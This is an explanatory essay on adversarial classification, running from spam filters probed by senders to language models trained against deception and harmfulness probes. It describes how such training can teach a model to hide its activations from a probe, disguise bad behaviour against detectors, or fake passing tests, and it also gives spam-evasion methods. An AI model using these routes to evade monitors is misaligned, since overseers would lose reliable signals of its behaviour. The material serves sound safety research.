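The sender in this game also knows every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered this unrealistic and studied a sender who can only submit messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The sender starts with one message that passes, one that doesn't, and an ideal message that makes the best sales pitch. Any change to the ideal message weakens the pitch. The sender tries to find a message that passes while weakening the pitch almost as little as possible, without needing an impractical number of test messages.

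If a linear filter's features can take any value, the sender can measure its weights. The sender first changes a blocked message into a passing one, one feature at a time, to find a point near the filter's boundary, and then varies each feature until the verdict changes. The less a feature has to move, the larger its weight. The optimal attack changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this method can get arbitrarily close to that optimum.

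Words are harder to handle because each is either present or absent. Deciding whether a particular word can affect the classifier's decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But the sender can find a message close to the ideal one without knowing all the weights. The sender starts from a message that passes and undoes its differences from the ideal message one at a time, or replaces two of them with a single new one. Each step is kept if the message still passes. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of differences.

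Lowd and Meek tried this on Hotmail filters like those in their innocent-word study. More than half the searches ended within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst ended 50% above it. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median search took 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against logistic regression. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. Some searches (16% against naive Bayes and 28% against logistic regression) failed at the start because the sender could not find a word in the message body that changed the verdict.

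Keeping the weights secret therefore makes an attack take more work, but doesn't prevent it if the sender can run enough tests. Lowd and Meek left open whether what a sender had learned would still help after the provider retrained the filter.

### Whether the two sides settle

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither side can gain by changing its own move alone. The example with "offer" and "meeting" has none, unless the players choose at random. Blocking every message that contains "offer" doesn't produce one, because the sender then has no reason to add "meeting", and the provider could gain by letting messages with both words through.

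Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists only for a special case, in which each change the sender might make either carries a fixed penalty or is impossible, and left the general question open. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) studied games in which both sides move at the same time. They showed that at least one equilibrium exists if each side's loss is a smooth, convex function of the filter's score, each side incurs a smooth penalty that rises more and more steeply as its moves get larger, and each chooses from a bounded range without gaps. The example doesn't meet these conditions, since a word is either present or absent and the verdict changes abruptly at the threshold.

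Having several equilibria can be as bad as having none. If each side plays its part of a different equilibrium, both may do arbitrarily badly. To guarantee a single equilibrium, the two loss functions must also have the same curvature, and the charges for large moves must be high enough. For a filter based on logistic regression that weights all messages equally, the second requirement is met if

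ρ(filter) × ρ(sender) ≥ 1

ρ(filter) sets the penalty for large weights in the filter, and ρ(sender) sets the penalty for moving messages away from their original form. If the penalty for changing messages is low, the provider has to keep the weights small. The guarantee is conservative, since repeated runs still reached the same equilibrium when the researchers violated this condition by a factor of up to four. At factors of eight and sixteen, some runs failed to converge or began to approach different equilibria.

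They also tested equilibrium filters on four collections of real e-mail, training each filter on 400 old messages and testing it on later mail. In pairwise comparisons over successive periods, the equilibrium version of logistic regression was significantly better than the ordinary version 59 times and worse 5 times. The advantage almost disappeared on a collection that covered only three months and shrank when the filters had more training mail. The equilibrium filters also took up to 150 times as long to train.

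Preparing for an adversary made the filter worse when there wasn't one. On mail from an e-mail provider, when the sender changed nothing, ordinary logistic regression had an F-measure, which combines precision and the true positive rate, of 0.957, and the equilibrium version had 0.924. When the sender made the equilibrium changes, the scores were 0.912 and 0.925. Preparing for change also helped on later mail, but this doesn't show that real spammers were playing this game, because later mail also differs in its topics.

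Spammers can often test a filter before a mailing, so Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, had the provider move first and the sender respond after seeing the filter. The provider chooses the filter that does best after the sender's best reply, as blocking every "offer" does in the example. This method doesn't need the equilibrium to be unique. On the same collections, their best filter won 57 comparisons against ordinary logistic regression and lost 5, but was nearly level with the Nash filter, at 16 to 14. It also won 48 to 9 against a version that assumed the sender wanted to harm the provider as much as possible. Spammers want their mail delivered, so assuming pure malice can make a filter too pessimistic.

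### Publishing the rule first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applied the same order of moves to decisions about people. Its example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their home, because this number predicts success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can raise the number by adding books that nobody reads.

One player, Jury, publishes a classifier f that gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The other player, Contestant, may then change an input x to Δ(x) at a cost c. On average over the population, each tries to maximize:

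Jury: P[f(Δ(x)) = h(x)]

Contestant: f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

Here h(x) is the correct verdict on the original input. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant changes an input only if the change costs less than 2.

Jury can sometimes cancel the effect of gaming by raising the cut-off. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), the correct cut-off is 50, and publishing a cut-off of 52 restores perfect accuracy. This works if everyone can raise their number by at most two, since only people who started at 50 or above can then reach 52. But qualified people who started between 50 and 52 now have to game the classifier to pass.

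Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal classifier when costs are "separable", meaning that c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. The cost of books fits this form, because someone who has 50 books and wants 100 pays for the extra 50. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separability a strong and somewhat unrealistic assumption. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a related hardness result for finding a locally optimal classifier.

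### Gaming and improvement

Jury's payoff depends on the original input, so nothing Contestant does can make a better verdict deserved. That is reasonable for unread books, but a student who studies for a test really does know more afterwards. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, built a model that includes both kinds of response. An agent divides a limited amount of effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees only features that depend on them:

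Fᵢ = fᵢ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢ xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the effort spent on action j, αⱼᵢ is how much that action contributes to feature i, and fᵢ is an increasing function that may have diminishing returns. The evaluator rewards the features but wants the agent to choose particular actions.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a rule that rewards higher feature values can get an agent to take the wanted actions exactly when the agent can't raise those values by shifting effort to unwanted actions. When such a rule exists, a weighted sum of the features is enough, with suitable weights.

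In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test only and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework only. If the test and homework count equally, studying adds 2 points an hour to the grade, and cheating or copying adds 1.5. If the test counts for 90% of the grade, cheating adds 2.7 points an hour, so the student cheats. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, no choice of weights would make studying the best option, because an hour split evenly between cheating and copying would add 2.5 points to both scores, more than an hour of studying would.

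The same reasoning applies to penalties. Let b be what an agent gains from bad behaviour compared with behaving well, p the penalty when a detector catches it, and d the cost of disguising it. Suppose the detector always catches open bad behaviour and catches disguised bad behaviour with probability q. Compared with behaving well, the agent's payoffs are:

open bad behaviour: b − p

disguised bad behaviour: b − d − q·p

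The penalty makes the agent behave better only if p > b and d + q·p > b. If only the first condition holds, the agent disguises the behaviour.

If the bad behaviour is worth b = 5 to the agent and the penalty for being caught is p = 10, the agent does best by behaving well when disguising the behaviour reduces its reward by 8. If disguise reduces its reward by only 2 and always works, the agent does best by disguising the behaviour, and even a penalty of 1,000 makes no difference. But if the reduction is still 2 and the detector catches one disguised case in ten, any penalty above 30 makes behaving well the best choice.

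In Kleinberg and Raghavan's example, a restaurant wants to rank higher on a review site. It can buy reviews to improve its rating, pay people to check in to increase its visitor count, or improve its food, which raises both. If the site ranks restaurants by a balance of the two measures, improving the food may be the best use of money. If the site uses reviews alone and they are cheap to buy, the restaurant may buy them and leave the food unchanged.

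A developer who penalizes a model with a probe's score usually won't know d or q in advance, but can set p and influence b. If a coding task is impossible and only passing the tests earns reward, honest work earns nothing, so the model gains a lot by faking a pass. Giving some reward for admitting that the task is impossible would lower b. The comparison with a rational agent is imperfect, because a training algorithm strengthens responses the model happens to produce rather than comparing all the options in advance.

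Later models make different assumptions about the agents. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) covers agents who want only to pass with a reasonably high probability and may not fully understand the classifier. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes an extension by Harris and colleagues in which improvement carries over to later rounds, as when a student still knows last term's material, but gaming doesn't. This lets the evaluator encourage a wider range of good behaviour.

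### Testing a classifier before anyone attacks it

Standard tests of a classifier use data that resemble its training data, so they can't show what an adversary would do. A designer who waits for attacks and then retrains leaves the classifier vulnerable to each new attack until the next retraining. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) recommend that the designer simulate likely attacks and prepare countermeasures before deployment.

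The designer specifies what the adversary wants, knows and can do. The adversary might know the training data, the features, the type of classifier or its exact weights, or might only be able to send test messages. The designer also specifies whether the adversary can affect the training data or only later messages, and which features the adversary can change without ruining the message. From these assumptions, the designer works out the best attack, then tests the classifier again on a set that includes it.

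In the example with "offer" and "meeting", this test would show that the first filter catches 720 spams normally but none if the sender can add one word, while a filter that blocks every "offer" catches 800 either way. Biggio and colleagues expect the approach to delay each step of the arms race by making attacks take more effort, but they don't claim that it ends the race. A simulation also covers only the attacks its designer thought of. A test that allowed senders to change only the wording would not have revealed the weakness to image spam.

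### Known costs, a single adversary and a fixed goal

Providers rarely know the sender's costs. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ(sender) from the most recent training mail, but its value hardly affected accuracy on that mail, so they had little basis for choosing it. Approximate costs may sometimes be enough. Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier on review spam from a Brazilian social network, even when the assumed costs were substantially wrong and there was little gaming.

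Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, include the uncertainty in the calculation. The provider simulates many possible senders with different gains and costs and finds the best change for each. The share of these senders who would turn x into x′ becomes a probability:

new P(x′ | spam) = Σ P(sender turns x into x′) · P(x | spam)

Suppose the provider in the example thinks the sender is equally likely to add "meeting" or not. The provider then expects 360 spams with "offer" alone and 440 with both words. The odds of spam are 6 and 11, both above 5.5, so the filter blocks every message containing "offer". Because the provider is uncertain about the sender, it has chosen the filter that earns a steady 500. But the provider must also guess what the sender expects the filter to do, which depends on what the sender thinks the provider believes, and so on. Naveiro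 and colleagues stop this regress at the level where the provider has no more information.

Most of these models also have only one adversary. Brückner and colleagues combine all senders, legitimate and abusive, into one player. Real spammers differ from one another, and the largest group in the archive that Calais Guerra and colleagues studied hardly adapted. The sums in the example are the same whether half the senders add "meeting" or the provider is unsure if a single sender will. A filter that assumes every sender will adapt would block messages with both words and let the original spam through. Training a model against a probe is closer to the single-adversary case, because only one policy is changing.

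The adversary's goal can also vary. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the sender only tries to get spam delivered, and never alters legitimate mail or the filter's training data. Biggio and colleagues also consider adversaries who want to make the classifier block legitimate users or to extract confidential information from it. A spammer who sends large numbers of nonsense words to a self-training filter, as Graham-Cumming did, may gain nothing from those messages at first. The spammer benefits only later, when the weakened filter lets other spam through, so a model that values each message separately would not predict that anyone would send the nonsense messages.

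## Why spam filtering still works

Fixed filters lose accuracy as spammers react to them, yet e-mail has stayed usable. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022), a post by a product manager for Gmail's security, reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) repeats the percentage and puts the number of blocked messages at nearly 15 billion a day. These are Google's own figures, and neither post explains how the company counts the spam it misses. If the figures are accurate, up to about 15 million unwanted messages a day still reach Gmail inboxes.

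Independent researchers tested the filters of several large providers as part of *Spamalytics*, a study of how much money spam makes (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers) used to send spam. The computers that sent the mail fetched their instructions from Storm's master servers through other infected computers, called proxies. The researchers ran eight proxies of their own and changed the instructions that passed through them, replacing the links in the spam with links to harmless copies of the advertised websites and adding their own test accounts to the address lists. They could then follow 470 million messages that Storm would have sent anyway.

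The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy. About 7 in 100,000 of the messages sent to the Gmail test accounts reached the inbox, compared with 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo, zero at Hotmail and 131 in 100,000 behind a commercial filter at the researchers' university. Storm's software was already varying the text of every message to get past filters. Kanich and colleagues warn against ranking the providers based on one short campaign, but all of them filtered it well.

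### Retraining on users' reports

Providers keep updating their filters. Gmail users can mark a message as spam or indicate that they want a sender's mail, and Kumaran calls this feedback key to the filtering. The reports are especially useful because they are mostly about the filter's mistakes. If a new disguise gets spam into inboxes, users can report it, which gives the provider labelled examples of that disguise.

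Spammers can't avoid this by sending less, because very few recipients buy anything. For every attempted purchase in the pharmacy campaign, mail servers accepted about 3 million messages. If only 1% of those reached an inbox and only one recipient in 1,000 reported the message, providers would still have received about 30 reports for each purchase.

Google hasn't said how much accuracy Gmail would lose without retraining, so the best evidence for the effect of retraining is still Lowd and Meek's experiment, in which it restored both filters almost completely. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, says that a new language model, trained on spam, phishing and malware, blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Users also reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of that holiday season than a year earlier. Google credits its new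 security features, but users may also have become less likely to report scams. Wen expected a second wave of attacks within weeks, as attackers adjusted.

### Signals that are costly to fake

A spammer can change a word with almost no effort, but other features of a message are harder to change. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about malicious programs. The attacker has to keep the program working, and appending harmless text to the file is much easier than altering the sequence of requests the program makes to the operating system. A spammer likewise needs a computer to send the mail from and, usually, a working link to a website.

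Providers therefore keep records of which computers and domains have sent spam. Kanich and colleagues checked Storm's workers against the Composite Blocking List, a public blacklist that held 4 to 6 million internet addresses at any one time. Of the 40,864 workers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on it. Most of these were on the list before the researchers saw them receive any instructions to send spam. Half of the others were listed within an hour and a half. At most of the domains Storm targeted, workers delivered a smaller share of their messages after being listed. The blacklist may not fully explain the drop, since filters could also have learned to recognise the content by then.

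A blacklist of domains is of little use if spammers can put someone else's domain in the "From" line. Three standards make such forgery harder. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the recipient's server can check. DMARC requires the domain in the "From" line to match one that SPF or DKIM has verified, and lets the owner specify what should happen to messages that fail. A spammer can still register a domain and authenticate its mail properly, but complaints then count against the spammer's own domain.

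Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail in 2022, and Kumaran reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching users fell by 75%. In February 2024, Google introduced stricter rules for bulk senders, those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, these senders must use all three standards, let users unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click, and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1%. The share should never reach 0.3%, or 15 reports per 5,000 messages. Higher rates make it harder to reach the inbox, and senders above 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems.

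Some details make the rules harder to get around. Google counts mail from all subdomains of a domain together, so splitting a mailing among them doesn't help. A domain that reaches the limit once remains a bulk sender permanently, and Google phases in enforcement faster for new domains. In November 2025, Google began stepping up enforcement, including temporarily and permanently rejecting messages that break the rules.

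*Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, a blog post by the e-mail authentication company Valimail, relays figures that Google gave to Forbes. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after the new rules, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024. These figures don't measure how much spam the rules stopped, because some of the missing messages may have been legitimate, and some spammers may have started to authenticate their mail.

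### Several filters at once

Suppose a blacklist stops 80% of spam, a check of the sender's domain stops 80%, and a text filter stops 90%. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4% of spam gets past all three. If a spammer finds wording that always gets past the text filter, the other two checks still stop 96% of the messages. In practice their mistakes overlap, since a spammer with a new domain may also have new computers that aren't on the blacklist, so the combined filter will stop less spam than these figures imply. Combining checks also increases false alarms. If each wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate mail, together they block about 0.3%.

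Providers combine the checks in different ways. Kanich and colleagues found that Hotmail refused most of Storm's mail at the server, while Gmail accepted a significant fraction and later sorted it into the spam folder. According to Kumaran, Gmail's filters use the sender's internet address, domain and authentication, along with users' feedback.

A text filter can also counter added innocent words by splitting each message into segments and assessing them separately, a defence described by Hotoğlu and colleagues. If one spammy segment is enough to mark a message as spam, innocent words elsewhere can't offset it. The method's developers found it more robust against such words than the usual filters.

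Google changed how Gmail's text filter represents words, to make distorted spellings less effective. Its method, RETVec (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), doesn't look words up in a fixed vocabulary, so "v1agra" is never an unknown word. It takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each as a 24-digit binary code. A small neural network then turns the resulting 384 digits into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained this network on words from 157 languages, with random typing errors added, so that versions of the same word get similar numbers that are distinct from those of other words. When one word in five contained a typing error, classifiers using RETVec were up to 15% more resilient than those using other methods.

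RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection by 38% and reduced false positives by 19.4%, according to a Google security blog post (2023). The post doesn't give the baseline, but it can't be the whole of Gmail's filtering, because a detection rate of 99.9% can't rise by 38%. If the 38% is a relative increase in the share of spam caught by the text classifier, the old classifier caught at most 72% of the spam it was tested on. That would mean Gmail's other checks were stopping much of what the text classifier missed.

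On 24 January 2026, an overload caused high failure rates in Gmail's spam checking for 4 hours and 53 minutes. Gmail put a warning on messages it hadn't scanned, and engineers temporarily turned off one type of message analysis to help the rest recover. Google's incident report (2026) doesn't give figures for how much more spam reached users, so we can't tell from it how much all these checks contribute.

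### What a spammer earns

A filter can let some messages through and still work if it makes spam unprofitable. Kanich and colleagues followed the pharmacy campaign from the address lists to the checkout page. Over 26 days, the worker bots they observed had instructions to send 347.6 million messages. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million. The messages led to 10,522 visits to the copied website, and 28 visitors tried to buy something. The site then showed an error message, so the researchers don't know whether they would have completed their orders.

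The 28 orders would have been worth $2,731.88. Pharmacies that advertised this way typically paid the spammer a commission of 40 to 50%, so the spammer's share would have been less than $1,400. Hiring someone to send the messages, at a reported price of just under $80 per million, would have cost more than $25,000. Storm kept sending the messages anyway, and Kanich and colleagues suggest that its operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and paid only to develop and maintain the botnet. The researchers estimated that they had observed about 1.5% of Storm, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at roughly $3.5 million a year, but they caution that this figure extrapolates from very few purchases.

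With a margin this thin, a modest improvement in filtering could make the campaign unprofitable. At a 50% commission, the campaign earned the spammer about $3.90 per million messages. Suppose sending a million messages cost $2. If a better filter halved sales, income would fall to $1.95, which is less than the cost of sending.

However, spammers who still make a profit on each extra message can respond to better filters by sending more. Kanich and colleagues write that they did, and cite an estimate of more than 120 billion spam messages a day. Blacklists drove spammers to botnets, and content filters drove them to vary every message, but neither had much reduced the overall problem. The filters mainly protected the people whose mail they filtered. Many of the domains that Storm targeted seemed to have no effective defence.

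### The banks behind the spam

Three years later, many of the same researchers looked for other ways to cut off spammers' income. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. Their programs visited the sites and grouped those selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software by the business behind them. The researchers then placed more than 100 orders to trace which banks received the payments. The 76 purchases for which they obtained transaction details went through only 13 banks.

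The team compared how concentrated each resource was and what it would cost a spammer to replace it, using 2010 prices:

| Resource | Concentration | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Web hosting | The largest host served just over 10% of the advertised domains | Infected computers at $5–10 per 1,000 in Asia, about $200 in the West |
| Domain names | One registrar had sold almost 40% | Often under $1 each in bulk |
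| Card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the goods | At least five days, plus fees and money held back |

The price of domains also gives a rough estimate of the cost of evading Gmail's limit for bulk senders. A spammer who used each domain for one day and stayed just below 5,000 messages would need about 200 domains to send a million. At a dollar each, the domains would cost $200, more than twice the price of sending a million messages in 2008. The pharmacy campaign earned far less than $200 per million messages, but a more lucrative fraud might easily cover the cost.

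Banks are much harder to replace. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the main study. Many businesses had changed banks by then, but nearly always to one the team had already identified. Only one new bank appeared, though three large pharmacy programs moved to it about the same time.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks that issue credit cards refuse certain payments to the banks on such a list. Sellers mostly reported their type of business correctly, which would make the payments easy to single out, and investigators could update the list with a few test purchases faster than a seller could open a new account. But the researchers only calculated how many spam-advertised sites would lose their payments. They didn't test a block, and sellers might have responded to one by disguising their transactions or finding other ways to get paid.

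### Spam written by language models

Language models make it easier to reword messages. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of fraudulent e-mails tailored to individuals, had five models write messages based on people's social media posts. It measured the overlap between messages for the same person by dividing the number of distinct words two messages share by the number that occur in either. The averages were 0.20 to 0.23. At that level, two messages with 100 distinct words each share about 35, many of them presumably words like "the" and "you". A filter that looks for near-copies of known spam would have little to match.

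Innocent words can also fool filters built on language models. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested filters based on the older models GPT-2 and BERT, which classified about 99% of the Enron e-mails correctly after two rounds of training. When the researchers inserted certain "magic" words or sentences into spam, the filters failed to flag any of it. The insertions had less effect when they came later in the message. These filters used only text, and the researchers hadn't retrained them on the altered spam.

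Both studies were done in the laboratory, so they don't show how much of the spam people receive was written by language models, or how often such spam gets past a provider that also checks the sender. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) addressed part of this question in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*. They used language models to turn real e-mails into 23,100 variants, and tested two newer models as filters, once with only the subject and body and once with the sender, links and attachments as well. Rewriting the body doesn't improve the reputation of the sender's domain or give the spammer a new bank account, so filters that use such information should lose less accuracy than filters that use only the text.

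### Labels, speed and the cost of each change

Retraining depends on having many reliable labels, and spammers can tamper with them. According to Hotoğlu and colleagues, Nelson and others disabled the SpamBayes filter with little knowledge of it and limited access to its training data. One defence completely blocked attacks that filled the training mail with dictionary words, but attackers who knew more about the specific messages they wanted the filter to misjudge remained hard to stop.

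Labels also have to arrive quickly. Most visits to the copied pharmacy site came within 24 hours of the spam, so a filter retrained two days later would have been too late for most of the people who clicked. Of the remaining visits, 10% came between a week and a month after the message.

A fraudster who uses a language model to write to one employee avoids most of these pressures. One message produces at most one report, and the provider may have no similar messages to learn from. A developer who refits a probe can face the same shortage of labels if the bad behaviour is rare. The fraudster doesn't need a merchant account to steal a password, and will never send 5,000 messages a day. A new domain for every target is a minor expense if the theft is worth thousands of dollars, whereas a few dollars per million messages could decide whether the pharmacy spammers made a profit.

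## Penalties whose gradient passes through the probe

A spammer has to find a filter's weak points by sending test messages, but a training algorithm can calculate a probe's weak points directly, because the probe is a formula that the algorithm can differentiate. In the most direct form of training against a probe, the developer adds the probe's score to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

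loss = task loss + λ · s(h), where s(h) = w · h + b

As before, h holds the activations and w the probe's weights. The number λ sets how much the score counts. To reduce the loss, the algorithm has to know how the penalty changes with the model's own weights, θ. The chain rule gives the answer:

gradient of the penalty = λ · (∂s/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ)

The middle factor describes how the score responds to the activations, and the last describes how the activations respond to a change in the model's weights. For a linear probe, the middle factor is w, the direction that the probe measures, so each update pushes the activations directly against that direction. Since w is the same for every text, the pushes from different texts add up when a change to the model affects all texts alike.

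The gradient doesn't pass through the model's choice of words, because that choice is discrete. The algorithm holds the text fixed while it computes the gradient, and the penalty acts only on the activations that text produces. The model's behaviour changes because later layers use the same activations to choose words, but the penalty doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

Some developers penalize the probe's estimated probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−s), instead of the raw score. The gradient is then p(1 − p) · w, which is small when the probe is confident. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A hinge loss, max(0, 1 + s), has a constant gradient until the score falls below −1, after which the gradient is zero.

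### Shifts, rotations and merged classes

Suppose a model has only two activations. Harmless texts produce (0, 0), harmful ones produce (2, 0), and the probe flags a text when its first activation exceeds 1. The probe catches every harmful text without a false alarm. The penalty pushes the first activation down, and if training lowers it by 2 for all texts, harmless texts move to (−2, 0) and harmful ones to (0, 0). At the old threshold, the TPR falls from 100% to 0%. But harmful texts still score higher than harmless ones, so the AUC stays at 1, and a new threshold of −1 separates the two kinds perfectly. If the later layers have adjusted to the shift, the model can still write exactly what it wrote before.

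Training could also rotate the activations by 90° around (0, 0), which moves harmful texts to (0, 2). The old probe then gives every text a score of 0, so its AUC drops to 0.5. Changing the threshold can't fix this, but a new probe that uses the second activation would work perfectly.

Real activations are scattered, so the probe makes some mistakes from the start. If both kinds of text spread around their centres in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the figures are:

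| Change to the activations | Old probe's TPR | Old probe's AUC | New probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Shift by −2 | 16% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 60° | 50% | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Rotation by 90° | 16% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Harmful texts move to the harmless centre | 16% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The shift and the rotations are examples of representation evasion, in which the activations change so that the probe misses responses it would have caught before training. A model can also learn semantic evasion, writing bad responses of a kind the probe already missed. Both are called obfuscation. Researchers can look for representation evasion by running the same text through the original and the trained model and comparing the probe's scores. The difference is called representation drift, and in the shift above it is −2 for every text.

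Only the change in the last row defeats both the old linear probe and a new one. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the two classes have equal average activations. A shift adds the same amount to both averages and a rotation preserves the distance between them, so neither can make unequal averages equal.

Activations can still carry the information when the averages are equal. If half the harmful texts sat at (0, 2) and the other half at (0, −2), their average would be (0, 0), the same as for harmless texts. No linear probe could use the difference, but a probe that squared the second activation would find every harmful text. One toy network had to keep using a quantity to do its task. Training it against a repeatedly refitted linear probe lowered a new probe's AUC to 0.62 at the probed layer, but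 the quantity could still be read from later layers.

### What adversarial training failed to remove

Fairness researchers trained networks against classifiers of this kind years before deceptive chatbots became a concern. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained small networks to classify tweets, for example by sentiment, without encoding the author's race, gender or age. A second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the attribute from the network's activations, while the network learned to make the adversary fail. A layer between them passed the activations forward unchanged and multiplied the gradient coming back by −λ. Because the adversary kept learning throughout, it was an adaptive probe, meaning a probe that the developer repeatedly refits to the current model. A frozen probe does not change during training.

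After adversarial training, a new classifier could still predict race better than chance, even though the adversary could not. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, where 50% is chance. Elazar and Goldberg then stopped training the network and fitted a new classifier with the same design on the same data. Its accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. When the network was trained without an adversary, the accuracy was 64.5%. For gender, adversarial training lowered a new classifier's accuracy only from 60.1% to 58.5%.

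Elazar and Goldberg found this gap surprising. They checked whether the network had only memorized how to hide the attribute in its training tweets, but new classifiers could recover it from those tweets too. One plausible reason is that the adversary was learning from a network that kept changing to defeat it, while the new classifiers learned from a fixed one. Stronger adversaries helped only partly. Training against five at once reduced the recovery of race to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn its main task. Restarting the adversary every few passes brought no further improvement.

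Later researchers tried both to strengthen the adversary and to do without one. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) uses several adversaries and encourages each to learn different features. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, instead fitted a linear classifier, deleted the direction it used from the activations, and repeated this until linear classifiers could no longer recover the attribute. *LEACE* provides a formula that does the same in one step while changing the activations as little as possible. These guarantees cover only linear classifiers. According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), nonlinear classifiers can still recover the deleted attribute, and removing it completely remains largely an open problem. Adversarial training also leaves traces. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*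 (2026), a logistic regression fitted after training recovered a considerable part of what the adversary had seemed to remove.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trace the failures to using a classifier as a stand-in for the concept. Suppose a network predicts people's professions, and a developer wants it to ignore gender. If profession and gender are correlated in the data, a probe for gender will probably give some weight to features of profession. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the gender features alone would allow perfect accuracy, because the extra features can widen the margin between the classes. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the network's information about professions and can leave some of the gender information in place. A deception probe could likewise give weight to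 a formal tone that was common in its deceptive examples, and a penalty would then discourage formality along with deception.

Elazar and Goldberg wanted to remove the information, so a new classifier that could recover it was a bad result. A developer who penalizes harmful or deceptive responses wants the model to stop producing them, but benefits if a new probe can still recognise them.

### Harmfulness probes, frozen and refitted

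Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of this on language models in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They started with an early version of Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its ability to refuse removed, both of which readily complied with harmful requests. They fitted probes to one layer's activations on labelled harmful and harmless answers. The models then wrote replies to harmful and harmless prompts, and training reduced a hinge loss on the probe's scores for those replies. The loss also included a KL penalty, calculated only on ordinary harmless conversations, to preserve the models' general abilities.

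Libon and colleagues compared a frozen probe with two kinds of adaptive probe. In one version, they continued fitting the existing probe after each update of the model, and in the other they discarded it and fitted a new one from scratch. (*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiments, calls these "warm-retrained" and "reinitialized".) They measured harm on a scale from 0 to 1, with a language model judging how much usable help each reply gave to a harmful request. From each run they selected the version of the model that scored lowest on a separate set of prompts while keeping at least 95% of its original performance on general benchmarks. The results for a single linear probe were:

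| Probe used in training | Harm, Mistral | Harm, Llama | New probe's AUC, Mistral | New probe's AUC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Warm-retrained | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reinitialized | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The frozen probe failed as the two-dimensional example predicts. Its loss fell to zero while the models went on giving harmful help. The scores of harmful and harmless replies both drifted down until the average harmful reply was on the safe side of the fixed threshold. The two kinds of reply remained separable throughout, and a new probe was as accurate as one fitted to the original model. Training against the frozen probe still reduced harm somewhat, especially in Llama.

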